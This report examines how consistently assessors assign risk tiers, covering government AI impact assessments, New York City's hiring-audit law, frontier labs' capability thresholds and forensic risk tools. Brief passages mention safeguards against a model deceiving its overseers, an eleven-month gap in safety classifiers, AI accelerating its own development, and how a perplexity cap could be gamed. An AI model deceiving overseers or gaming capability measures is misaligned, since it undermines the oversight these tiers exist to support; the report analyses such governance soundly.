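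The resulting score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level. Level I (little to no impact) runs from 0% to 25%, Level II (moderate) from 26% to 50%, Level III (high) from 51% to 75% and Level IV (very high) from 76% to 100%. Higher levels bring stricter peer review and more human involvement in decisions. The official description gives only whole percentages, so the level of a project with 43 points (25.4%) is unclear.

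Suppose a department plans to use software to rank grant applications. Its team calculates a raw score of 90 (53%) and a mitigation score of 61, which puts the project at Level III. The team answered "no" to a one-point mitigation question about the audit trail because the system's log leaves out a few minor steps. A colleague thinks the log is good enough and would answer "yes", which would raise the mitigation score to 62 and trigger the deduction of 13.5 points. The project would then score 76.5 (45%) and drop to Level II.

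The same disagreement would not matter for a project with a raw score of 70, which is at Level II with or without the deduction. The deduction lowers the level only for raw scores of about 44 to 49, 87 to 99 and 129 to 149. Disagreements about risk questions can also change the level near a cut-off. For example, a three-point answer would move a project from 84 points (Level II) to 87 (Level III). Forensic assessors have the same problem near cut-offs, but a one-point disagreement changes their score by only one point, while one mitigation point in the Canadian tool can take 13.5 points off the raw score or none.

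The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the project gets no credit for a safeguard that nobody can confirm, but it can understate risk on risk questions. A team that hasn't found out whether its system uses sensitive data could get a lower level than a team that checked and found that it does. Two assessors who agree on what every question means could therefore still reach different levels, with the less informed one tending to reach the lower level.

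Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, when they know least, and again before the system goes into use. Comparing the two versions would show how much levels change as departments learn more, but the instructions ask them to publish the later version as the final result. The instructions also recommend that a team with several kinds of expertise fill in the form together, which probably improves the answers but leaves no record of any disagreement within the team.

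One published example is the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps officials manage their claims workload. The system had a raw score of 30, a mitigation score of 29 and an impact level of 1, so the rules required no peer review and no notice to the people affected. On the current scale, 30 points would be 18%, and the project would need another 14 points to be clearly at Level II. An assessor would have to disagree with several answers, or with a few heavily weighted ones, to change the level.

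Counts of published projects at each level are weak evidence of consistency. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat used an earlier version with 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, and the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the scoring algorithm has changed too, so the same level may mean different things in different years. Even within one version, a large number of Level I projects could mean that departments automate only harmless decisions or that they score themselves leniently. Testing consistency would require a second team to answer the questions again with access to the same facts, because rescoring the published answers would only check the arithmetic.

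### "High-impact" uses in the US government

US federal agencies use two tiers for their own AI. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) defined the upper tier in an April 2025 memorandum. A use is "high-impact" if the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to housing or credit, health or critical infrastructure. Among other duties, agencies must test such a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it and offer people human review.

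OMB also lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, crime forecasting, federal hiring and decisions about benefits. An agency official can decide that a use in one of these categories doesn't meet the definition of high-impact by documenting the reasons and notifying the agency's chief AI officer, who may overrule the decision. Agencies therefore classify their own systems, but they must publish a summary of the reasons and give the reasons to OMB on request.

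Federal agencies reported about 3,600 AI uses for 2025. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 445 of these (12.3%) as high-impact. The share varies widely by agency. The Department of Veterans Affairs had 215 of the 445, according to Government Executive (2026), and U.S. Medicine puts the department's inventory at 367 uses, so the department labelled about 59% of its uses high-impact. Without Veterans Affairs, the government-wide share would be about 7%. NASA listed 425 uses and labelled one high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

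Some of this gap surely reflects real differences in how the agencies use AI, since Veterans Affairs runs hospitals, while NASA told FedScoop that most of its AI is still in research. But a strict agency and a lenient one would also report different shares even if their systems were identical, and the inventories don't show how much of the gap comes from each cause. FedScoop had earlier questioned the low number at the Department of Health and Human Services, which reports more AI uses than any other agency. Part of the reason may be that, by Brookings' figures, only 20% of that department's uses support health and medical services, compared with 45% at Veterans Affairs. Those figures don't show whether the two departments would put the same diagnostic tool in the same tier.

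Products that many agencies buy are a natural place to look for disagreement over tiers, but the agencies' individual entries may not show it. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify common commercial uses as a group and requires individual entries only for those that are high-impact. If one agency puts an off-the-shelf chatbot in the high tier and nine others don't, only the first agency's use may appear as an individual entry.

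Most of the argument about the definition concerns the words "principal basis". Agencies put 110 uses in a separate class for uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact but the agency decided were not. That is about one for every four uses they labelled high-impact. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that many agencies gave the "principal basis" test as their reason, and she called the definition extremely narrow. The computer scientist Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, said it can be very hard to tell whether an output is the principal basis for a person's decision. She thinks it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision process.

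Friedler's question would probably produce more agreement among assessors, because they can answer it from a description of the workflow. To judge whether an output is a principal basis for a decision, an assessor has to know how much weight officials give it, and two officials in the same office may weigh it differently. Her test would also enlarge the high tier by including systems that supply one minor fact among many. OMB allows a high-impact label whether or not a person oversees the decision, so an assessor can't rule out the label just because someone does.

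### What happened when agencies looked again

Brookings compared the 2024 and 2025 inventories and matched more than 1,000 uses by agency and name. The upper tier in 2024 was called "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting", and its test was broader than the 2025 one, covering AI that controlled or significantly influenced an outcome. Of the matched uses in that tier, 175 (85%) were in the new high-impact tier a year later and 32 were not. Eight matched uses that had been outside the upper tier in 2024 were in the high-impact tier in 2025.

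If 1,000 uses were matched, the labels agreed for 96% of them, and kappa was about 0.87. This is far higher than the alpha of 0.32 in the experiment by Hanif and colleagues, but kappa here mostly measures each agency's agreement with its own label from the previous year, which its staff could see. It shows that agencies rarely change their labels, and it would be just as high if every agency had repeated an earlier mistake.

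The change of definition lowers the figure. More than half of the downgraded uses, including FBI software for sorting threats, moved because the agency no longer considered the AI a principal basis for a decision, and those agencies may have applied both definitions correctly. However, Brookings could match only uses that kept their names, which raises the figure because agencies are more likely to reclassify systems that they rename or redesign.

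Changes within 2026 are more revealing because the definition stayed the same. Agencies had until 3 April to apply the required safeguards to high-impact uses or stop using them. Around that date, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the Environmental Protection Agency moved an AI records system out of the high-impact tier. The Department of Energy did the same with two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, so the safeguards were no longer required for them.

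The Department of Homeland Security revised its inventory about three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department had downgraded a few systems and upgraded one, a tool that airport security staff use. The department said it downgraded a database of visa applicants that draws on facial recognition because the database works as an advanced search function and isn't a principal basis for any decision. It gave no reason for downgrading a mobile identity tool for travellers, and it deleted its earlier description of the tool's safeguards.

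Officials may have made these changes because they read the rule more closely, learned new facts about how staff use a system, or wanted to avoid the duties. The timing makes the last explanation plausible, although a deadline also gives officials an honest reason to check their labels. Outsiders can't distinguish a corrected mistake from a downgrade made to avoid the duties by looking at the inventory alone, so a written justification for each change would help.

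### What inspectors and auditors found

Veterans Affairs gives its staff two general-purpose chat tools that they may use with patient information, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. It put neither in the high-impact tier, though it did put Ambient AI Scribe, a specialised tool for clinical documentation, there. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) challenged this difference because staff were using the chat tools for similar work. In a collection of 135 prompts that staff had shared with colleagues, 79 were clinical, most commonly requests to draft notes or summarise a patient's care.

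The department's leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and said that users were responsible for what they did with them. They were classifying the product by its general purpose, while the inspectors looked at how clinicians used it. The inspectors have the better case because OMB's tiers apply to uses. If an agency thinks a clinical note drafted by one program is risky enough to require safeguards, it needs a reason to treat a note drafted by another program differently. An argument that neither tool belongs in the high tier would be an argument for downgrading the scribe.

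The inspectors recommended that the department evaluate the chat tools as high-impact and require safeguards, but they did not assign a tier themselves. The Under Secretary for Health agreed, at least in principle, with all their recommendations. The inspectors chose these tools because they saw a danger to patients, so the case can't show how often a second assessor would disagree with the department's other labels. It also shows that an inventory may reveal little about actual use. The department had no way to measure how widely staff used the chat tools for clinical work, or to identify the records staff had used them to write.

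Other auditors found systems missing from the inventories altogether. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, identified several AI tools that were not in the tax agency's inventory. Tax officials said they had hired contractors to provide these tools for building criminal cases. The Small Business Administration published no inventory for 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. In an earlier review of 23 agencies, GAO told 15 of them to correct or complete their inventories.

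Omitting a system damages the record more than mislabelling it, because readers can't question a label that was never published. Omissions can also bias estimates of how common high-risk systems are. The published share of high-impact uses will be too high if agencies mostly omit trivial tools, and too low if they mostly omit sensitive ones, such as tools for criminal investigations. GAO's example suggests the second, but a few tools at one agency are not enough to settle the question.

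### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, also divides software into two groups. Employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor check it for racial and gender bias every year, publish the results and notify applicants. Employers whose software falls outside the definition have none of these duties.

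The definition covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. Under the city's rules, software does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Wright and colleagues, points out that two employers can therefore use an identical model and have different duties because one gives its score slightly more weight. Each employer also decides how to describe the weight it gives the score.

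Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for the required documents as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. They found audits posted by 18 of the 391 employers and notices posted by 13. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted audits. The sample was mostly firms that hire Cornell University graduates, so the figures may not hold for shops or restaurants.

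The students found no published audit for about 95% of employers, but Wright and colleagues explain that nobody can tell how many of these employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or might never have heard of the law. It might also have paid for an audit and chosen not to publish it, or published it where the students couldn't find it. They call this situation "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One employer posted an audit but added that, in its opinion, the law didn't cover the tool.

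The missing audits also distort what the published ones show. Of 386 comparisons between groups in the published audits, only nine had a selection-rate ratio below 0.8, which US regulators commonly treat as a warning sign of discrimination. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail this test, and that some clients had declined to publish their results. If they are right, a researcher who used only the published audits to check covered tools for bias would see mostly tools that passed.

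In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, a rare case of two official assessors examining the same firms. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one issue of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential issues, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the issues concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting of results.

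Kappa can't be calculated from the counts of one and 17, because one company could have several issues. If the 17 issues were at 17 different companies, including the one the city had flagged, the two assessors would have agreed on 16 of the 32 companies and kappa would be about 0.06. If all 17 were at five companies, including that one, they would have agreed on 28 and kappa would be about 0.30. Publishing the number of companies with at least one issue would considerably narrow the range of possible kappa values.

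The two reviews also differed in method. The city's staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, so part of the gap may reflect how thoroughly each side looked. The state auditors were checking the city's work and had reason to look for what it had missed. Their findings are potential violations, and the city declined to fully investigate all of them, saying it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The comparison is good evidence that a quick official review can miss most of what a thorough one would flag, but weaker evidence of how much two equally careful assessors would disagree.

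All 32 companies had already published a bias audit, so nearly all of them had presumably accepted that the law might cover their software. The state's review therefore covered how well firms had carried out their duties, but not whether firms that had published no audit had classified themselves correctly. Complaints were unlikely to reveal those firms either, since 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the responsible department, according to DLA Piper.

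The city's oversight of its own AI has a similar gap. City & State (2026) reports that the State Comptroller's office, in a separate review, criticised the city for making some risk assessments voluntary and for relying on agencies to report which AI tools they use.

### Dutch and South Korean procedures

For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked government organisations directly about their AI systems instead of relying on the public register of algorithms. Seventy organisations reported 433 systems, only 5% of which were in the register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they used. These figures depend on what the organisations told the auditors.

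South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, imposes duties on companies with "high-impact" AI systems in areas such as healthcare, energy, hiring and loan decisions. A company must check for itself whether its system is high-impact, and can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm the answer. The ministry may consult a committee of experts.

This procedure could produce the kind of data that the other records lack if the ministry asked each company to classify its own system first, then published the company's classification alongside the ministry's. The cases would still not be typical, because companies that are sure of their tier have no reason to ask. Agreement would therefore probably be lower in these cases than among all systems. Companies that suspect the answer would be "high-impact" may also prefer not to ask, which would leave their systems out of the record.

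### The European Commission's draft guidelines

The EU has no comparable record because its high-risk rules don't apply yet. The European Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification in May 2026 but had not issued a final text by early December. The examples in the guidelines would settle some of the disputes that arose elsewhere.

Under the EU AI Act, a provider couldn't move a system out of the high-risk tier just by adding a human reviewer. However, the Article 6(3) exemption depends partly on whether the system materially influences a decision. Providers could argue over that much as US agencies have argued over the "principal basis" for a decision.

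The draft does not accept exclusions that appear only in the terms of service. For uses on the EU's list, this also counters the Veterans Affairs leaders' view that responsibility lies with the user. It would not determine whether drafting clinical notes is on that list.

In New York, identical software can carry different duties because employers give its score different weight. This should be less common in the EU, where the tier depends mainly on the intended purpose. The draft's paired examples, such as shift schedulers with and without worker ratings, also give assessors something to compare similar products against. The examples are less useful for products that resemble them less, and they don't help an assessor who can't find out what data a scheduler uses.

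EU records will have one advantage over New York's, because researchers will be able to find exempted systems in the register and ask another assessor to classify them. But a provider that concludes its product is not on the list of high-risk uses does not have to register it, so researchers will not be able to use the register to find mistakes of this kind.

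## Case reports of capability tiers for the most advanced models

Nobody appears to have measured how often different assessors assign the same advanced model to the same capability tier. The evidence consists of a few cases in which outsiders examined a developer's decision or publicly disputed it.

### How companies decide that a model has reached a threshold

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework for assigning capability tiers to their most advanced models. Each company's staff test new models for the dangerous abilities that its framework describes, and senior people decide whether the results are strong enough to show that a model has reached a given tier.

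The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two tiers, High and Critical, which apply separately to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs safeguards before release. A Critical model could open up new routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards during development too. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision.

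The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework sets an alert threshold below each dangerous capability level, so that a model triggers a warning before reaching that level. An internal governance body then judges whether the safeguards are adequate. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision when the company classified Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Anthropic's current policy also requires risk reports that are open to external review. Both companies still decide the tiers of their own models.

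Test scores alone can't determine which capability tier a model belongs in, because no company can give a model to real terrorists to see whether it helps them build weapons. Staff have to judge how well scores on safer tasks predict that danger. The tests also have too few difficult tasks. Of the 228 tasks that the nonprofit evaluator METR used to measure how long a task a model can complete, only five would take a person 16 hours or more, The Decoder reports. METR therefore gives no precise estimates for models that can do tasks of that length.

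The companies also set their cut-offs in different places. For AI that speeds up AI research, Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. One of OpenAI's criteria for its Critical tier is producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's framework refers to progress "substantially accelerating" from historical rates, which leaves more to judgement. A company whose progress had become three times as fast would meet Anthropic's threshold but not this OpenAI criterion, even if everyone agreed on the measurement.

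### Claude Opus 4 and the precautionary tier

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the protections of its third safety level, although it had not established that the model needed them. That level was meant for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one small trial, described in the safety document published with the model, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic had ruled out the need for the third level for earlier models, but decided it could not do so for Claude Opus 4. It ruled out the need for the fourth level and left the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 at the second.

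OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, when it treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that the agent had reached the threshold.

Decisions like these change what a tier means, because a precautionary high tier contains both models that have the dangerous ability and models whose developers couldn't show that they lack it. Suppose a company tests ten models. Three clearly have the ability, four clearly don't, and three are unclear, each with a 30% chance of having it. If the company puts only the three clear cases in the high tier, every model there is dangerous, but it misses about one dangerous model on average. If it adds the unclear cases, it misses none, but only about 65% of the models in the tier are dangerous on average. Researchers who later find these false alarms shouldn't count them as a failure of the scheme, because the company accepted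 them to avoid missing a dangerous model.

The precautionary rule at least gives companies a good reason to test. If a company tests too little to rule out the higher tier, its model is placed there, whereas a Canadian department that doesn't know the answer to a question gets the lower score. But if the tests become too easy for all models, every new model will go in the higher tier. The rule would then no longer distinguish between new models, and researchers would have no lower-tier models to compare them with.

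A tier also does not guarantee that its safeguards work. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's report, says that Anthropic revised one of its ratings for chemical and biological risk after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous use. A researcher who assumed the safeguards had worked throughout would draw the wrong conclusion from the absence of harm in those months.

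### METR and Anthropic on the pace of research

The clearest case of two assessors judging one developer concerns how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the threshold in Anthropic's policy can be met in two ways. The first is to build a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings what previously took two. For the doubling to count, it must be plausible that AI accounts for a substantial part of it, and likely that continuing the trend would bring more acceleration.

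Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered models up to 15 July. The public version put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, although SiliconANGLE notes that the company was less confident than before that it was below the threshold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less firm, with a central estimate of just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above two.

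METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR had access to the private version of the report, and calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

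METR also made its own estimate for October in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, its staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

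The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. The table below gives METR's estimates from this index, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The private report's indicator and the staff poll come from Brinsa, and the amount of code comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

| Measure | Speed-up |
|---|---|
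| Code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 against 2024 | 8 |
| Staff's average estimate of their own speed-up, informal poll, October 2026 | about 12 |
| Leading indicator in the private August report, calculated by METR | 1.97 |
| Growth of the benchmark index since October 2025 against the earlier rate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
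| The same index with other developers' models included | 1.4 |

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how a staff speed-up of 12 is consistent with a doubling of progress. A model's capabilities depend on the computing power used in training and how efficiently the training methods use it. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, the methods must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of the amount of work, so researchers would have to do four to nine times as much. Cotra raises this to about ten times because good ideas become harder to find.

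That calculation makes the poll less absurd but doesn't confirm it, because Cotra's assumptions are very rough and people are poor judges of their own productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that even a fourfold speed-up of all staff work was very unlikely for an earlier model. An assessor who read "twice as fast" as a claim about employees would have put Anthropic over the threshold long before one who assessed the models.

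On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced in a filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. In a safety document dated the day before, the company said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

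### Facts, definitions and the cut-off

METR and Anthropic largely agreed on the facts. METR took the 1.97 figure from Anthropic's own numbers, and Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers on both sides leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by 15 July. Their main disagreement about the August report was how to describe a result so close to the threshold. "Less than two" was accurate as a central estimate, but it did not show how easily the true value could have been two or more.

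The October figures show that a single verdict is unreliable this close to the threshold of two. If the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 reflects ordinary measurement error around a true value of 1.9, an assessor has about a 40% chance of getting an estimate above two. Two assessors with independent errors of this size would reach opposite verdicts almost half the time. The real uncertainty is larger, because the interval doesn't account for the choice of which models to include.

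The definitions leave more room for disagreement. Anthropic's policy compares current progress partly with the fastest sustained pace the company achieved without much help from AI, while METR's benchmark estimate uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. If part of that period was unusually slow, as METR warns it may have been, the later acceleration looks larger. The index also covers tasks with clear answers, whereas the policy is about progress in general.

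METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration in October. If the same share applies to the figure of 1.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Anthropic could still have met the threshold, because the policy requires only that AI account for a substantial part of a doubling. An assessor who thought that AI had to produce the whole doubling would say that Anthropic was still short of the threshold.

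Readers have drawn different conclusions even from the same chart. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a reader on the forum LessWrong refitted the public chart as a one-off jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. This refit puts the lasting acceleration below the threshold. The data from unreleased models are evidence against a jump with no lasting acceleration, but the refit includes both a jump and lasting acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. An outsider with data only from released models would therefore have been more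 likely to choose the lower tier.

The November decision also depended on the definition counting expected doublings as well as observed ones. This is sensible for a warning threshold, because the research behind faster models has already happened by the time their scores arrive, so a company that waits to observe a doubling may act too late. But it also makes the decision much harder to check. The filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen.

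Assessors can also agree on a tier but disagree about whether the developer's evidence justifies it, and a count of matching tiers would miss that disagreement. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) accepted that the risk from automated research was very low but found the company's evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR based its own conclusion partly on its tests and on the lack of reports that the model had automated any key field.

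### A dispute over an OpenAI model

In February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High in cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that label. The decision was precautionary, like the one on Claude Opus 4. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, then alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore a California law that requires developers to follow their published frameworks. The group said that the High label required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for instance by deceiving its overseers, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

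OpenAI replied that its framework was worded ambiguously and that it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model had both High cybersecurity ability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. A spokesperson told *Fortune* that the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, that internal experts including the Safety Advisory Group had confirmed this, and that the company was confident it had complied with the law. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

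Both sides accepted the High label but disagreed about which duties came with it, so a study that measured only agreement on tiers would have missed the dispute. OpenAI may well have intended the narrower rule, but its reply would be more convincing if it had clarified the text before having to apply it to a model. OpenAI also treated uncertainty inconsistently. It gave the model the higher cybersecurity tier because it couldn't rule out that the model needed it, but relied on proxy tests to conclude that the model lacked the autonomy that would have triggered further safeguards.

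### Yardsticks that everyone can agree on

A single number would avoid many of these arguments. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, which bring it into the tier for models with systemic risk. A common way to estimate the total is

training operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

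Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Increasing the training data to 17 trillion tokens raises the total to 1.02 × 10²⁵ and puts the model above it. Two engineers with the same records would nearly always agree on which side of the threshold a model falls.

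Their agreement wouldn't show that the threshold separates dangerous models from safe ones. If a new method makes training ten times as efficient, a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations can match an older one trained with 3 × 10²⁵, but only the older one is over the threshold. Anthropic's acceleration is a real example. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. A regulator who tracked only compute would have missed the change that METR and Anthropic were arguing about.

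The Act treats the threshold as a presumption. A provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. These corrections make a model's tier more likely to match its risk, but they also reintroduce judgements on which assessors may differ.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

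perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 in 20 would have a perplexity of 20, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, so lower is better. If two laboratories ran the same model on the same text, divided into tokens in the same way, they would get almost exactly the same figure, which is far closer agreement than any group of lawyers has achieved with the AI Act's tiers.

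Anthropic's Jared Kaplan responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

The first objection is serious for a risk tier because a model can become much better at finding flaws in software by learning to use tools, check its work and persist for hours, even if it predicts the next word of an ordinary article no better than before. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, can teach these skills. A company at its perplexity limit could therefore use it to keep making its model more capable without crossing that limit. A developer could also easily game the test by having the model spread its probabilities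 more evenly, which would raise its perplexity and make it look weaker, and then removing the change before using the model.

Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI, but anyone can check these objections without trusting him. Despite them, an unexpectedly low perplexity could still prompt a closer examination, much as the compute threshold does in the EU, as long as nobody takes a high perplexity as proof of safety.

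### The limits of a few cases

The cases above involve a handful of models from two companies, and people wrote about them because something was new or disputed. They can show how assessors come to disagree but not how often they do. METR's work isn't a test of inter-rater reliability, because METR read Anthropic's conclusions and relied on Anthropic's data.

The assessors also have financial interests. A week after announcing that it had met its threshold, Anthropic was preparing to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion. The sale could have biased Anthropic's judgement in either direction. Alarming news may put off buyers, but rapid progress may attract them, and leaving a known risk out of a prospectus can lead to lawsuits.

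METR took no payment from Anthropic, which lowers the risk of the allegiance effect found among paid forensic experts. But METR depended on the company for access and received free use of its models. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

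Anthropic controlled what METR could see and publish. Partway through the assessment, it dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said the details could help other developers move faster, which may be true and would be a legitimate safety concern as well as a commercial one. Outsiders still can't repeat the assessment, and even people who saw the redacted evidence could plausibly interpret some of it in several ways. Giving a second evaluator the same private files, but not METR's conclusions, would show how closely the two agree without publishing any secrets.

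No model has caused a catastrophe of the kind these tiers are meant to prevent, so researchers cannot check the tiers against actual harm. Even if 30 high-tier models had caused no catastrophe, the 3/n bound would rule out only a rate above about 10% per model, and models from one company share too many features to count as independent cases. Researchers could instead test predictions about developments that would precede the harm. If Anthropic gave an outside body a sealed forecast of how fast its next models would improve, anyone could compare it with the results when those models arrived.

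## Follow-up studies of how well forensic risk tools predict

Forensic risk ratings, unlike AI capability tiers, can be checked against a long record of outcomes. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) combined 73 samples from 13 countries, with 24,847 people whom assessors had rated using one of nine common tools. Over an average of about four years, 5,879 of them (23.7%) offended.

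### Screening out low-risk people

Fazel and colleagues treated a moderate or high rating as a prediction that the person would offend. In the typical sample, 41% of people whom violence tools rated moderate or high were later violent (the positive predictive value), and 91% of those rated low were not (the negative predictive value).

The tools flagged 92% of the people who were later violent as moderate or high risk, but rated only 36% of the others as low risk. The median base rate of violence was 32%. In a group of 1,000 people with that base rate, the tools would flag 294 of the 320 who were later violent and 435 of the other 680. The flagged group would include nearly three-quarters of everyone, so its rate of violence (40%) could not be far above the average. Only 26 of the 271 people rated low (10%) would be violent. A low rating therefore cuts the estimated risk by about two-thirds,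 while a moderate or high rating raises it by only a quarter.

Part of this imbalance comes from the cut-off. When Fazel and colleagues left out everyone rated moderate, the tools separated the remaining people much better. The diagnostic odds ratio, which compares the odds of a flag among people who offended with the odds among people who didn't, rose from 6.1 to 16.8. A decision-maker who reserves detention for people rated high will make fewer false alarms than expected from the 41% figure, but will miss more people who later become violent.

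The tools for sexual offences and for crime in general also flagged many people who did not reoffend.

| What the tools predict | Median base rate | Share of people rated moderate or high who offended |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 32% | 41% |
| Sexual offences | 17% | 23% |
| Any offence | 28% | 52% |

In their review, Fazel and colleagues convert the 91% into a "number safely discharged", 1 / (1 − 0.91) − 1, or about 10. For each person rated low who was violent after release, a hospital could expect to release ten who were not. It would have to detain about two people rated moderate or high to prevent one from being violent. They conclude that the tools can help screen out low-risk people but should not be the only basis for detention, sentencing or release. That seems right, although whether releasing ten people safely justifies releasing one who is violent is a political question.

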